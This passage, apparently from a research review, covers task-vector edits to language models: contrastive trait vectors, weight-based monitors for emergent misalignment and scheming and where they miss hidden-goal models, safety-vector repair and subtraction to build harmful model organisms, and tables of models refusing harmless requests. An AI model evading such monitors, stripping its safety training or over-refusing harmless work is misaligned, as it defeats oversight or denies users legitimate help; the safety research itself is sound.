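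Wang and colleagues also added the style vectors to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a finished chat model from the same family, which is closer to what Fierro and Roger do. On average, a given λ shifted the style only 58% as much as it had from the original starting point. If the effects were linear, the shifts would have been equal. The length vector kept its full effect on everyday requests but only 38% of it on school mathematics. Wang and colleagues point out that a chat model starts nearer the middle of the range, so it has less room to move, and that verbosity means something different in a calculation than in a conversation.

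Their length vector also changed how complicated the sentences were, presumably because the verbose training answers had longer and more involved sentences. This is the same problem as above, in which a second difference between the data sets ends up in t. Length and sentence structure are easy to measure. With sycophancy, it is harder to notice that a vector has changed something else, and harder to decide whether the opposite should be bluntness, disagreement or just accuracy.

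### Is the contrast better than a single fine-tune?

The clearest comparison comes from *C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), which fine-tuned six models on harmful requests followed by refusals, for five kinds of request. The resulting models refused 93 to 100% of harmful requests, but also between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless ones. *C-ΔΘ* then trained a second fine-tune on the same requests followed by compliance, and used the difference between the two fine-tunes. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused, then the share of harmless requests refused, for Google's Gemma-3-4B.

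| Kind of request | Contrast, λ = 1 | Contrast, λ = 1.5 | Contrast, λ = 2 | Refusal fine-tune alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 83.6% / 2.2% | 96.0% / 7.8% | 99.2% / 42.0% | 99.8% / 57.0% |
| Hate | 86.4% / 1.0% | 92.4% / 1.4% | 96.8% / 4.2% | 99.6% / 18.6% |
| Health | 47.2% / 4.2% | 89.0% / 40.2% | 99.0% / 89.2% | 99.4% / 83.4% |
| Legal | 23.8% / 3.2% | 81.8% / 34.4% | 96.6% / 86.4% | 99.2% / 90.8% |
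| Sexual | 83.0% / 3.6% | 99.0% / 32.2% | 100.0% / 82.0% | 99.6% / 68.6% |

The unedited model refused 0.4% of harmless requests. The contrast looks far better than the single fine-tune at λ = 1, but much of that advantage disappears at λ = 2, where the contrast refuses nearly as many harmful requests as the single fine-tune does. At that setting, the contrast is slightly worse on health questions. Kasliwal and colleagues treated the refusal fine-tune as having no strength setting, but its task vector can be multiplied by 0.5 like any other, and they did not try scaling it. Some of the benefit in the table may therefore come from the moderate coefficient rather than the subtraction.

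Refusals of harmless health questions rose from 4.2% to 40.2% in one step, which also fits the algebra. Both fine-tunes used only harmful requests and differed in whether the answers refused or complied. So t is a direction for refusing in general, and neither run had harmless examples to teach the model when not to refuse. Kasliwal and colleagues reduced the problem by training only a small set of weights, under 5% of the model, that seemed to drive refusal. In tests on crime requests with Llama-3.1-8B, their method refused 2.6% of harmless requests, compared with 15.4% for a less selective contrast that refused harmful requests at a similar rate. They ran each setting with only one random seed.

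Perin and colleagues compared single and contrastive task vectors for character traits. The next table shows the results for removing a trait, again from Llama-3.1-8B with a prompt that elicits the trait. Lower trait scores are better.

| Trait | Trait score before | After subtracting single vector | After subtracting contrast | Mathematics score, single | Mathematics score, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
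| Evil | 95.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| Hallucination | 97.5 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 75.6 | 0.3 |
| Sycophancy | 92.1 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 76.7 | 77.6 |

Subtracting two opposite fine-tunes removed more of every trait than using one. For evil and sycophancy, it also left the school mathematics score at its original 77.1. The hallucination edit reduced that score almost to zero, but general knowledge fell only from 68.3 to 64.2, so the edit can't have ruined all of the model's abilities.

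A possible explanation is that subtracting w both removes the trait fine-tune and adds the opposite one, since θ₀ − w = θ₀ − τ₊ + τ₋. Adding the opposite fine-tune probably helps explain why the edit is stronger than plain negation, but it also brings in whatever habits the opposite answers taught. The opposite of making things up may be declining to answer without firm evidence, and a model that did this on arithmetic questions would score close to zero. Perin and colleagues' scores don't show whether this happened.

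In tests of adding vectors to induce traits, neither kind was consistently better. Across three traits and two models, the single vector produced the higher trait score in three cases and the contrast in the other three. Where the contrast won, it also reduced math performance more, in one case to a score of 36.1. The contrast is therefore better supported for removing traits than for inducing them, and using it still requires checking the model's capabilities each time.

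### Using the vector as a monitor

Fierro and Roger also use contrastive weight vectors to examine models without editing them. Suppose that someone fine-tunes a model on new data, producing a task vector τ. If that training made the model more evil, τ should point partly in the same direction as a contrastive vector for evil. They measure this with the cosine,

cos(w, τ) = w·τ / (|w| |τ|)

where |w| and |τ| are the lengths of the vectors. The calculation needs only the weights before and after training and a vector made in advance. Nobody has to find a question on which the new model misbehaves, which is the appeal for emergent misalignment, where the bad behavior appears far from the training data.

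A single "evil" task vector would contain s, the weight change that both fine-tunes share, so any fine-tune with similarly formatted answers might match it, including harmless ones. Subtracting the opposite fine-tune removes s, which makes a match better evidence of the trait.

Fierro and Roger tested the idea on fine-tunes that cause emergent misalignment and on controls. They made some reference vectors from personality questions and others from the misalignment data sets. Cosine similarity mostly predicted which fine-tunes had used misaligning data, with a few odd exceptions, and it worked better for LoRA fine-tunes than for full ones. They doubt the result is much use yet, because a developer can do little with a single number that may be unreliable.

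The cosine is also hard to interpret because a low value may just mean that the fine-tune taught many other things. If a new update is 10 units long and only 1 unit lies along w, the cosine is 0.1, even if that one unit is enough to make the model dangerous. Even two LoRA runs on similar mathematics problems can have a cosine near zero, so a low value doesn't show that a model is safe. The threshold has to come from harmless fine-tunes made in the same way, because real training data can produce higher values than chance would. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a different reference direction, the gradient of a misalignment score, and found that the first training step on harmless chat matched it slightly better than the first step on insecure code.

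Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, shows how much the training method can matter. Paul made 38 adapters and trained a classifier on features of their weight changes. The classifier perfectly separated normal adapters from ones trained to prefer harmful or unhelpful answers, though the test set had only 11 adapters. But it rated every adapter built directly from steering vectors as healthier than every adapter trained on bad preferences. The steering-vector adapters also produced broken text, so they are an extreme case. Still, a monitor calibrated on one kind of training may fail on another, and Fierro and Roger's vectors come from supervised fine-tuning on short answers.

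*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes another monitor, which doesn't need a trait vector. It finds the directions in which a fine-tune changed each layer most, then flags inputs whose activations line up with them. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), this stops up to 100% of requests that contain a hidden trigger, with under 1% false alarms. The method can find a change that nobody thought to look for, but it flags an input only once someone has sent it to the model. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracks activations along seven trait directions during training. Across 468 saved models, this method missed 1.8% of the misaligned ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others. The paper warns that new training setups may require recalibration.

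### Misalignment that people cannot recognize

Every vector described here comes from examples that people, or a model following their instructions, could label as bad. Fierro and Roger acknowledge that the vectors may therefore capture only the kind of misalignment that humans can detect. Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, have the same problem. Users of either method have to hope that a direction learned from obvious cases also covers subtle ones, and Fierro and Roger say it is unclear how justified that hope is.

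They see one advantage over probes. A change in the weights is present as soon as training ends, while a probe reads activations and may find nothing until a situation brings out the bad behavior. The disadvantage they see is that a model might become misaligned by reasoning its way to a harmful plan while it runs, without training having pushed it toward a bad character. There would then be no "evil" change in the weights to find.

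Fierro and Roger think this could become a serious problem with widely superintelligent AI, but that before then, most of the dangerous forms of misalignment would leave a trace in the weights. Their example is a scheming model, which behaves well in training to protect its own goals. Training would have shifted its weights toward those goals and away from ordinary decency, and a contrastive vector might detect that shift.

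That argument makes it plausible that a trace exists, but it gives less reason to think that the trace lies along w, and the cosine does not measure any component orthogonal to w. A vector made by asking a model to act evil represents openly evil behavior, and emergent misalignment is a favorable test because models with it often behave that way. A model that had learned to be patient and polite while pursuing a different goal might have little in common with that vector or those models. A better test would use model organisms that are polite but have a hidden goal, and a reference vector made without any examples of them.

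## What does adding or subtracting a safety vector do?

Fine-tuning a chat model often weakens its refusals, even when the new data is harmless. Adding a safety vector to the fine-tuned weights usually restores most of the refusals, but in some tests it also erased much of what the model had learned from fine-tuning. Subtracting the vector from a chat model should make it answer harmful requests. There is much less evidence about what else would change, and a willingness to answer anything is a different trait from malice, deception or sycophancy.

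### How RESTA builds the vector

*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) introduced RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". The obvious safety vector is the aligned chat model's weights minus those of the pretrained base model. But the usual alignment methods teach a model to be helpful and harmless at the same time, so this difference contains the ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation as well as the habit of refusing. Adding it to a fine-tuned chat model would affect all of these at once.

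Bhardwaj and colleagues instead took the aligned model and made a copy whose safety they had trained away. According to their earlier work, a copy made like this stays about as helpful and capable as the original. The difference between the two should therefore be mostly safety:

δ_safe = θ_aligned − θ_unsafe

The safety vector δ_safe is the task vector of the harmful fine-tune with its sign reversed. Adding it is thus a form of negation, but the model being repaired is a third one, fine-tuned for another purpose.

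RESTA assumes that ordinary fine-tuning adds a useful change, τ_task, and also moves the model some distance κ against the safety vector:

θ_ft = θ_aligned + τ_task − κδ_safe

Adding λδ_safe then gives

θ_ft + λδ_safe = θ_aligned + τ_task − (κ − λ)δ_safe

If λ equals κ, the safety loss cancels. If λ is larger, the model is more likely to refuse than the original chat model.

Suppose the aligned model has weights (1.0, 2.0, −0.5) and the safety vector is (0, 0.4, 0). Fine-tuning on mathematics changes the weights by (0.3, −0.2, 0), which cancels half of the safety vector, so κ is 0.5. Adding half the safety vector gives (1.3, 2.0, −0.5), which restores the second weight and keeps the change that mathematics training made to the first. But if the safety vector were (−0.2, 0.4, 0), the same edit would also lower the first weight from 1.3 to 1.2, undoing a third of that change. Most of the later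 methods try to prevent this loss.

### How much safety came back

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on five harmless kinds of data: general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, programming, and mathematics. They then added half the safety vector to each model and had GPT-4 judge how often the models gave harmful answers. On three sets of harmful questions not used to make the vector, the original chat model gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time. LoRA fine-tuning raised this to 18.6%, and adding the safety vector lowered it to 6.2%. The rate fell to 5.1% when they also deleted a random 30% of the fine-tuning's weight changes and scaled up the rest to compensate, a technique called DARE. For full fine-tuning, the paper reports that adding the vector lowered the rate from 9.2% to 1.5%, although its scores for the separate tasks average about 10.9% before and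 2.0% after.

The repair was weaker in other languages. In models fine-tuned with LoRA, it reduced harmful answers to questions in Vietnamese from 53.6% to 27.4%, and in Chinese from 55.1% to 37.8%. The original model's rates were 10.2% and 15.3%.

Task performance fell only slightly. The paper reports relative reductions of 2.41% for LoRA and 0.47% for full fine-tuning, which correspond to average losses of 0.8 and less than 0.1 percentage points. The largest drop was in programming, where the LoRA model's score fell from 15.9% to 14.6%.

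The most likely side effect of strengthening refusals is that the model also starts to refuse harmless requests, which those task tests would not detect. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. They made one vector for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, each from two opposite fine-tunes, and added both to Llama-3.1-8B. With vectors from a training method called DPO, the edited model refused 10% of harmless factual questions. With vectors from PPO, another training method, it refused 70%, though its harmlessness score rose from 3.3 to 5.9.

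RESTA did worse when other groups tested it. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tested it on four models, each fine-tuned separately on mathematics and on medical questions. It reduced harmful answers in all eight cases on their main safety test, but removed between half and nine-tenths of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. In *ENCHTABLE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied it to public models that others had fine-tuned. The share of unsafe answers fell from 80.2% to 2.0% in a programming model but rose from 8.3% to 23.3% in a medical one. In a model based on Mistral-7B, the share barely changed, from 64.8% to 64.5%.

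Both groups were promoting rival methods and may have put less effort into tuning RESTA. Still, the results differ so much between models that a single fixed strength is unlikely to suit all of them. A safety vector that is much longer than the fine-tune's own task vector can swamp it, and one that is much shorter may do nothing. Wu and colleagues therefore set the strength in proportion to the ratio of the two lengths:

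λ = β |τ_ft| / |δ_safe|

where τ_ft is the fine-tuned model's whole task vector and β is a constant. They also weaken the edit in layers where the two vectors use similar directions, and they change how they train the safety vector. When they edited only the attention layers (the parts that let the model relate each word to earlier ones), unsafe answers fell to 0.3% in the medical model and 15.0% in the Mistral one. The medical model's accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 61.7% under RESTA and 73.7% before any edit. The new scaling was not enough by itself. In the programming model, it left unsafe answers at 64%, the new training without it left them at 81%, and the two together brought them down to 3%.

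### Merging with the original model

Perhaps the simplest repair uses no safety vector at all. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, average the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from:

θ = (1 − λ)θ_aligned + λθ_ft

with λ between 0 and 1. In RESTA's terms, this equals θ_aligned + λ(τ_task − κδ_safe), so it shrinks the useful change and the safety loss by the same factor. The advantage is that nobody has to train a harmful copy or collect any safety data. It helps only if the new skill survives the shrinking better than the damage does.

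In some cases, merging clearly reduced compliance with harmful instructions without lowering the task score. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on conversations between doctors and patients, complied with 30.1% of the requests in one set of harmful instructions, and merging reduced this to 0.3%. On a second set, compliance fell from 38.9% to 4.1%. The task score rose slightly, from 0.571 to 0.574, though it measures only how closely the answers resemble reference answers. On reasoning problems, merging raised accuracy from 67.8% to 69.2% and cut compliance on the first set from 4.3% to 0.6%.

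Farn and colleagues chose λ by task performance alone, so these safety gains did not come from tuning on the safety tests. But merging can only move a fine-tuned model toward the original model, including the original's faults. One fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model complied with 8.1% of the requests in the second set, slightly less than the original model's 9.1%, and merging raised its rate to 9.4%.

### Repairing only some layers

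SafeMERGE, the method that Djuhera and colleagues propose, leaves most of a fine-tune alone and edits only the layers that seem to have drifted. It needs a second LoRA adapter, trained to give safe answers to harmful requests. In each suspect layer, the fine-tune's update ΔW_ft gives way to a weighted average of the two adapters' updates:

ΔW = λΔW_ft + (1 − λ)ΔW_safe

To find the suspect layers, Djuhera and colleagues start with V, the aligned weights minus the base weights in that layer. This is the difference that RESTA avoids because it mixes safety with helpfulness, but here it only helps to choose layers and never enters the edited model. They compute

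ρ = cos(ΔW_ft, VVᵀΔW_ft)

and edit the layer if ρ falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8. Multiplying by VVᵀ keeps mainly the part of the update that acts on the same outputs as alignment training did, so ρ is low when the fine-tune mostly changed other outputs.

A low ρ is meant to indicate drift away from safety, but reversing the sign of ΔW_ft reverses both arguments of the cosine and leaves ρ unchanged. An update that exactly undid the alignment training would get the same score as one that repeated it. The safe adapter may therefore contribute more to the results than the choice of layers does.

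The results are good. The table shows task accuracy, then the share of answers to harmful requests that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | RESTA | Merged with original | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 55.2% / 5.0% | 72.6% / 12.5% | 57.1% / 5.8% | 64.5% / 8.1% | 72.2% / 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1, mathematics | 73.8% / 11.3% | 78.2% / 28.3% | 74.2% / 11.9% | 77.1% / 13.5% | 78.5% / 8.8% |
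| Qwen-2.5, mathematics | 54.6% / 14.2% | 77.0% / 22.1% | 56.3% / 18.3% | 65.7% / 17.7% | 78.4% / 10.1% |

SafeMERGE kept nearly all of the task accuracy, and in the two mathematics rows it made the model safer than the original. The extra safety presumably came from the safe adapter's training, since merely undoing the damage from fine-tuning could not be expected to produce it. The fairest comparison is therefore with mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data from the start. On mathematics, that gave 77.4% accuracy and 12.5% unsafe answers for Llama-3.1, and 77.8% and 12.5% for Qwen-2.5, so SafeMERGE's lead over this approach is modest. Its practical advantages are that it works on models that have already been fine-tuned and that one safe adapter can serve many tasks.

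### Adding the whole of alignment

Some specialist models never had any safety training because their developers started from the base model. For these, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, propose MergeAlign, which adds the full difference between the aligned and base models:

θ = θ_base + τ_domain + (θ_aligned − θ_base)

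Here the mixture of safety and helpfulness is less of a drawback, since the specialist lacks the general chat training too.

They tested the method on Llama-3 models for medicine and finance. The medical model's share of safe answers rose from 29.7% to 98.3% on one set of harmful prompts and from 67.8% to 99.7% on another, matching Meta's own chat model. Its average score on medical tests fell by 0.04 points, to 61.3%. The finance model became about as safe, and its average score fell by 0.4 points. Scores on individual tests changed more, but the gains and losses partly cancelled out. The finance model's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 67.6% on questions that require calculation and rose from 65.6% to 74.3% on judging whether financial news is positive or negative.

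MergeAlign also worked on a programming model from the Qwen-2.5 family, but it made the family's mathematics model worse at mathematics and less safe. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. Another possibility is that specialist training had moved this model so far from the base model that adding the two vectors no longer combined their effects cleanly.

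### Keeping only part of the vector

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, return to RESTA's safety vector and filter it before adding it:

θ = θ_ft + λPδ_safe

P is a projection, calculated separately for each weight matrix from the outputs that matrix produces when the aligned model is run on harmful requests paired with refusals. A singular value decomposition gives the few directions in which those outputs vary most, and P keeps the part of δ_safe that lies along them. Damirchi and colleagues used a similar projection to remove the shared part of a toxic task vector. In LSSF, the number of directions kept for each matrix depends on how widely the information about refusing is spread, and the strongest directions get extra weight.

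The best evidence for the filter comes from a test without any downstream task. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further on safety data, which raised its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 87% to 98% but lowered its score on hard reasoning problems from 68.3% to 20.0% and on instruction following from 81.7% to 35.0%. When they added only the filtered part of the same weight change to the original model, safety again reached 98% and the other two scores were 68.5% and 81.9%, so most of the damage came from the part that the filter removes.

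LSSF also did much better than RESTA at repairing fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models. One such model sorted questions by topic with 63% accuracy but refused only 4% of harmful requests. RESTA raised refusals to 33% but cut accuracy to 25%, while LSSF raised refusals to 100% and left accuracy at 64%. RESTA probably damaged the model, since it could then neither sort questions nor refuse reliably, so RESTA's strength may have been badly set. With Qwen2.5 on the same task, the gap was small. RESTA reached 63% accuracy and 94% refusals, compared with 68% and 100% for LSSF.

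The fine-tuning data in these experiments also seem to have included harmful examples, which would explain the very low refusal rates before repair. A safety vector made from harmful training should be especially good at reversing that kind of damage, so the near-perfect scores may not carry over to models that stopped refusing after fine-tuning on harmless data.

### Subtracting the vector

A researcher who wants a harmful model organism could reverse the sign and compute

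θ_aligned − λδ_safe

Subtracting RESTA's vector from the aligned model at strength λ = 1 returns the unsafe model that the researcher already trained to compute the vector, because θ_aligned − (θ_aligned − θ_unsafe) = θ_unsafe. Subtraction gives a new model only at other strengths or on other models. Values of λ between 0 and 1 could show how much a model's safety has to weaken before a test detects the change. Subtracting the vector might also make another fine-tune of the same model less safe.

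Subtracting MergeAlign's vector from the aligned model returns the base model, because the vector is the whole difference between the two. The base model continues text and has not learned to act as an assistant. It would answer some harmful requests, but so differently from a chat model that it would poorly represent one that had lost its safety training.

The closest published experiment is by Liang and colleagues, who varied the coefficients of their helpfulness and harmlessness vectors from −1 to 1 on Llama-3.1-8B. Negative coefficients had the expected inverse effects, so subtracting the harmlessness vector made the answers more harmful, as scored by an automatic judge. However, they had trained their starting model only to follow instructions, so it had no separate safety training to lose. They also found that harmless and harmful training do not produce exactly opposite task vectors.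 The cosine between the two vectors was between −0.47 and −0.68 in three models, whereas exact opposites would have a cosine of −1. Subtracting a harmlessness vector is therefore not equivalent to training a model to be harmful, and model organisms made in these two ways may behave differently.

A limited literature search found no study that subtracted a safety vector from a safety-trained chat model and then tested the resulting model for malice, deception or sycophancy.

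### Lost refusal and bad character

RESTA makes its vector using an unsafe copy trained on harmful questions with helpful answers, which suggests what such tests would find. In those examples, the assistant still does what the user wants, and the only change is that it doesn't refuse. If the training generalizes in the obvious way, the unsafe copy will give real instructions to a burglar who asks how to open a lock and still give sound advice to a parent who asks how to treat a child's burn.

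A malicious model would also be dangerous to the parent, as a model with emergent misalignment can be. A deceptive model would mislead its user, and a sycophantic one would praise a bad business plan because its owner seems proud of it. A model willing to answer dangerous questions need not have any of these traits, and could criticize the business plan bluntly.

Nearly all the safety tests in this work measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, so they cannot distinguish these traits. One set of harmful instructions that Farn and colleagues used has a category for fraud and deception, but it tests whether the model will help a user deceive somebody else. A low score on such a test is good evidence that the model is refusing harmful requests again, but it is little evidence about whether a repaired model is honest with its users, or whether adding a safety vector would help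 a model with emergent misalignment.

The traits may still overlap inside a model. The evidence on this comes from activation steering. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) found that removing the refusal-related directions from a mixed steering vector made a model more compliant with harmful requests, which suggests that refusal is partly separable from the rest of the vector. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct toward sycophancy also raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers by 10.6 percentage points. Removing a direction learned from three other steering vectors cut the increase to 4.7 points and left the sycophancy in place. Removing a direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself brought the success rate below that of the unsteered model.

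So making a model sycophantic can weaken its refusals as a side effect, and most or all of this effect can be removed separately. The experiment does not show that weakening refusals makes a model sycophantic. If sycophancy and refusal are as separable in the weights as they seem to be in the activations, a negated safety vector would be a poor way to build a sycophantic model organism, and a vector trained on sycophancy would be better.

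## Do traits survive when several weight changes are merged?

A developer who wants one model to have a specialist skill, a friendly manner and dependable refusals could train each one separately and add up the weight changes. Results so far are mixed. In one experiment, five personality traits all survived a merge, though the researchers could control each one less precisely. In another, the model kept its habit of refusing almost intact but mostly lost its ability to grade how harmful a request is, even though the two task vectors were almost perpendicular, which in theory should help both survive.

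### When weight changes add up

Merging several task vectors gives the weights

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

where θ₀ is the shared starting point and each vector has its own scaling coefficient. The ideal outcome is weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's behavior only on inputs from its own task. Let f(x; θ) be the output on input x of a model with weights θ, and let Dᵢ be the set of inputs that belong to task i. Weight disentanglement requires that

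f(x; θ₀ + Σλₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + λᵢτᵢ) for x in Dᵢ

f(x; θ₀ + Σλₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀) for x outside all of the tasks' sets

A model with a medical vector and a programming vector should answer a medical question as if it had only the medical vector, and a cooking question as if it had neither.

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* derives a condition for this from the same small-edit approximation as before, in which an edit τ changes the output by about τ·∇f(x). With two vectors at full strength,

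f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ₁·∇f(x) + τ₂·∇f(x)

On an input from task 1, the last term is interference, so disentanglement requires τ₂·∇f(x) = 0 for every x in D₁ and τ₁·∇f(x) = 0 for every x in D₂.

The updates have to be small because the approximation leaves out terms that mix the two vectors. The first of these is τ₁ᵀHτ₂, where H now contains the second derivatives of the output. This term quadruples when both vectors double in length, and it can be nonzero even when they are perpendicular.

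Song and Zheng give a related bound for averaging two models. The error of the averaged model exceeds the average of the two models' errors by at most (M/8)|θ₁ − θ₂|², where θ₁ and θ₂ are the models' weights and M is the maximum curvature of the error. Models fine-tuned from the same base model have similar weights, which keeps this term small. But if the second model is bad at the first model's task, the average of their errors on that task is already high. The bound therefore limits how much error averaging can add but does not guarantee that either skill survives.

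The angle between the vectors matters because training on task 1 moves the weights along the gradients for task 1's inputs. If ∇f(x) on those inputs points roughly along τ₁, the size of the interference is

|τ₂·∇f(x)| ≈ |τ₂| |∇f(x)| |cos(τ₁, τ₂)|

It is small if τ₂ is short or nearly perpendicular to τ₁. However, τ₁ is the sum of thousands of training steps, and the gradient for a single prompt may point in a different direction. This may be partly why the average cosine did not predict which skills the robot arm kept.

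The paper argues that the vectors are nearly perpendicular because a well-trained network uses different internal features for different tasks. It treats each column of a weight matrix as one feature and proves that, for small edits, tasks with no features in common do not interfere. It also shows that the columns in a CLIP image model are mostly at close to 90 degrees to each other. This is weak evidence, because random columns with hundreds of entries would be too. The paper also acknowledges that real tasks often share features.

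Its remedy, OrthoReg, is the training penalty that also improved subtraction in image models. For the update ΔW in each layer, it adds

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

to the training error, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the columns of ΔW are perpendicular to one another and each has length 1. It sees only one task at a time, but the paper argues that it also limits the length of the task vector and pushes vectors for different tasks toward right angles. Cosines between the vectors for different image tasks did fall.

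With eight task vectors added to ViT-L/14, OrthoReg raised the merged model's average accuracy from 84.1% to 88.2%. As a percentage of the separately fine-tuned models' accuracy, this was a rise from 89.2% to 100.1%, which the paper interprets as almost no interference. But these figures also imply that the separate models' accuracy fell from about 94% to about 88%, which accounts for much of the relative rise.

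These are all image classifiers, and the definition also fits character traits poorly. Sycophancy can appear in almost any conversation, so it has no set of inputs of its own. Someone who merges a vector for friendliness with one for honesty wants both traits in the same answer. This requires the effects to add up on the same input, without either vector changing the other trait.

### Sign conflicts, TIES and DARE

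Two fine-tunes may push the same weight in opposite directions, and adding them then cancels part of what each one learned. TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", is a common way to deal with this. It works in three steps:

1. In each task vector, set the smallest changes to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining positive changes and the remaining negative ones, and elect the sign with the larger total.
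3. Average only the changes that have the elected sign.

Here is the calculation for two vectors with three weights, where the first step removes the smallest entry of each vector.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.02 |
| Vector B | −0.3 | −0.02 | 0.5 |
| Plain average | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| TIES | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The plain average leaves weight 1 almost where it started, which suits neither task. TIES keeps A's change there and discards B's, because 0.4 is larger than 0.3. If all of B's changes were four times as large, TIES would keep B's −1.2 and discard A's change. So when signs conflict, TIES can keep a vector's changes just because that vector is longer, for example because its fine-tune ran for more steps.

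*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) introduced DARE, which sets each weight change to zero with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, vector A might become (0.8, 0, 0.04). The expected value of each change Δ stays the same, because (1 − p) × Δ/(1 − p) = Δ. Individual changes can end up far from their original values, but a layer's output sums over many weights, so the errors largely cancel.

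DARE randomly drops some of the weight changes from fine-tuning and rescales the rest. Yu and colleagues could remove 90% of the changes this way, and sometimes 99%, with little effect on performance. They could remove more from larger models. Without the rescaling, dropping 30 or 40% made results noticeably worse. The method also depends on the changes being small. Ordinary fine-tuning seldom changed a weight by more than 0.002, but continued pretraining soon produced changes of around 0.03, and DARE then failed.

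DARE is appealing for merging because it makes direct conflicts rare. If two vectors each keep a random 10% of their entries, both change the same weight only 1% of the time. The benefit is less certain than this suggests, because the expected value of τ₂·∇f(x) is also unchanged. To a first approximation, DARE adds noise without changing the average interference. Any improvement has to come from effects that the linear approximation misses, or from combining DARE with a method like TIES that treats conflicting weights differently.

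*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that, of the methods it compared that work directly on the weights, only simple addition of task vectors consistently made merged language models better than their parent models. TIES gave no significant gains. The study measured general performance, so traits could behave differently.

### Five personality traits in one model

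Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, merged traits from the Big Five, a standard set in psychology made up of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on ten groups of 10,000 dialogues, one group for the high end and one for the low end of each trait. They then subtracted the original weights from those of each fine-tuned model to get ten personality vectors. To measure the result, they interviewed each model with a 44-item personality questionnaire and had a GPT model score the answers from 1 to 5.

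Scaling a single vector gave good control over the strength of a trait. As the coefficient rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the trait score rose with it, with a correlation above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for a method that adjusts individual neurons. Coefficients above 1 made the trait stronger than in the fine-tuned model. At 2.0, for example, the model with low agreeableness produced the line "you're just a pawn in my game". Performance on a test of instruction following stayed stable across this range.

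For the merges, Sun and colleagues added five vectors at once, one for each trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low. The correlation between the intended strength and the questionnaire score dropped:

| Method | Questionnaire | Writing sample |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Addition with DARE | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| TIES | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Prompt describing the traits | 0.83 | 0.29 |

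(The writing sample is a 300-word self-description, which a program scored for language typical of each trait.)

The traits survive merging, but control over them is much coarser. DARE helped a little on the questionnaire and more in the writing sample, while TIES alone made hardly any difference. Asking for the traits in the prompt beat every merge on the questionnaire, but the best merge did as well as the prompt in the writing sample. Prompts that list trait adjectives may have an advantage on the questionnaire because it covers much the same qualities.

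Part of the correlation's drop from 0.9 may come from the narrow range of coefficients tested rather than from interference. Sun and colleagues kept each of the five coefficients between 0.1 and 0.4 because instruction following declined once their sum exceeded 2.0. That restriction would lower the correlation even if each vector worked as well as it did alone.

They blame overlap between the vectors, whose cosines with one another were above 0.3. The overlap appears to include the high and low versions of the same trait, which one might expect to point in opposite directions. As with the contrastive vectors, write the two versions as s + t and s − t, where s is what the dialogues have in common and t is the trait. If s and t are perpendicular, the cosine is

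(|s|² − |t|²) / (|s|² + |t|²)

which exceeds 0.3 only if s is at least a third longer than t. Each personality vector would then contain more general chattiness than personality.

The shared part, s, becomes a problem in a merge because it accumulates. Five vectors with coefficient λ add up to 5λs + λ(t₁ + … + t₅), so at λ = 0.4 the model gets each trait at 0.4 of its trained strength but the shared part at twice its trained strength. That fits the decline in instruction following when the coefficients total more than 2.0. It might also help explain why subtracting the vectors for evil, hallucination and sycophancy together damaged Llama-3.1's mathematics far more than subtracting any one of them. Subtracting each low-trait vector from its high-trait counterpart before merging should remove most of s. Sun and colleagues had the vectors to do this, but their main experiments do not include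 it.

Their negation test supports the same conclusion. Subtracting a high-trait vector lowered every trait, with extraversion falling from 2.80 to 1.35. Subtracting a low-trait vector also lowered the scores below the original model's in the paper's table, for example from 4.24 to 3.44 for openness, although the text reports that they rose. The edited models had started to give disclaimers that an AI has no feelings. Subtraction seems to have mostly removed the model's tendency to talk about itself as if it had a personality, whether the vector came from the high or low end of the trait.

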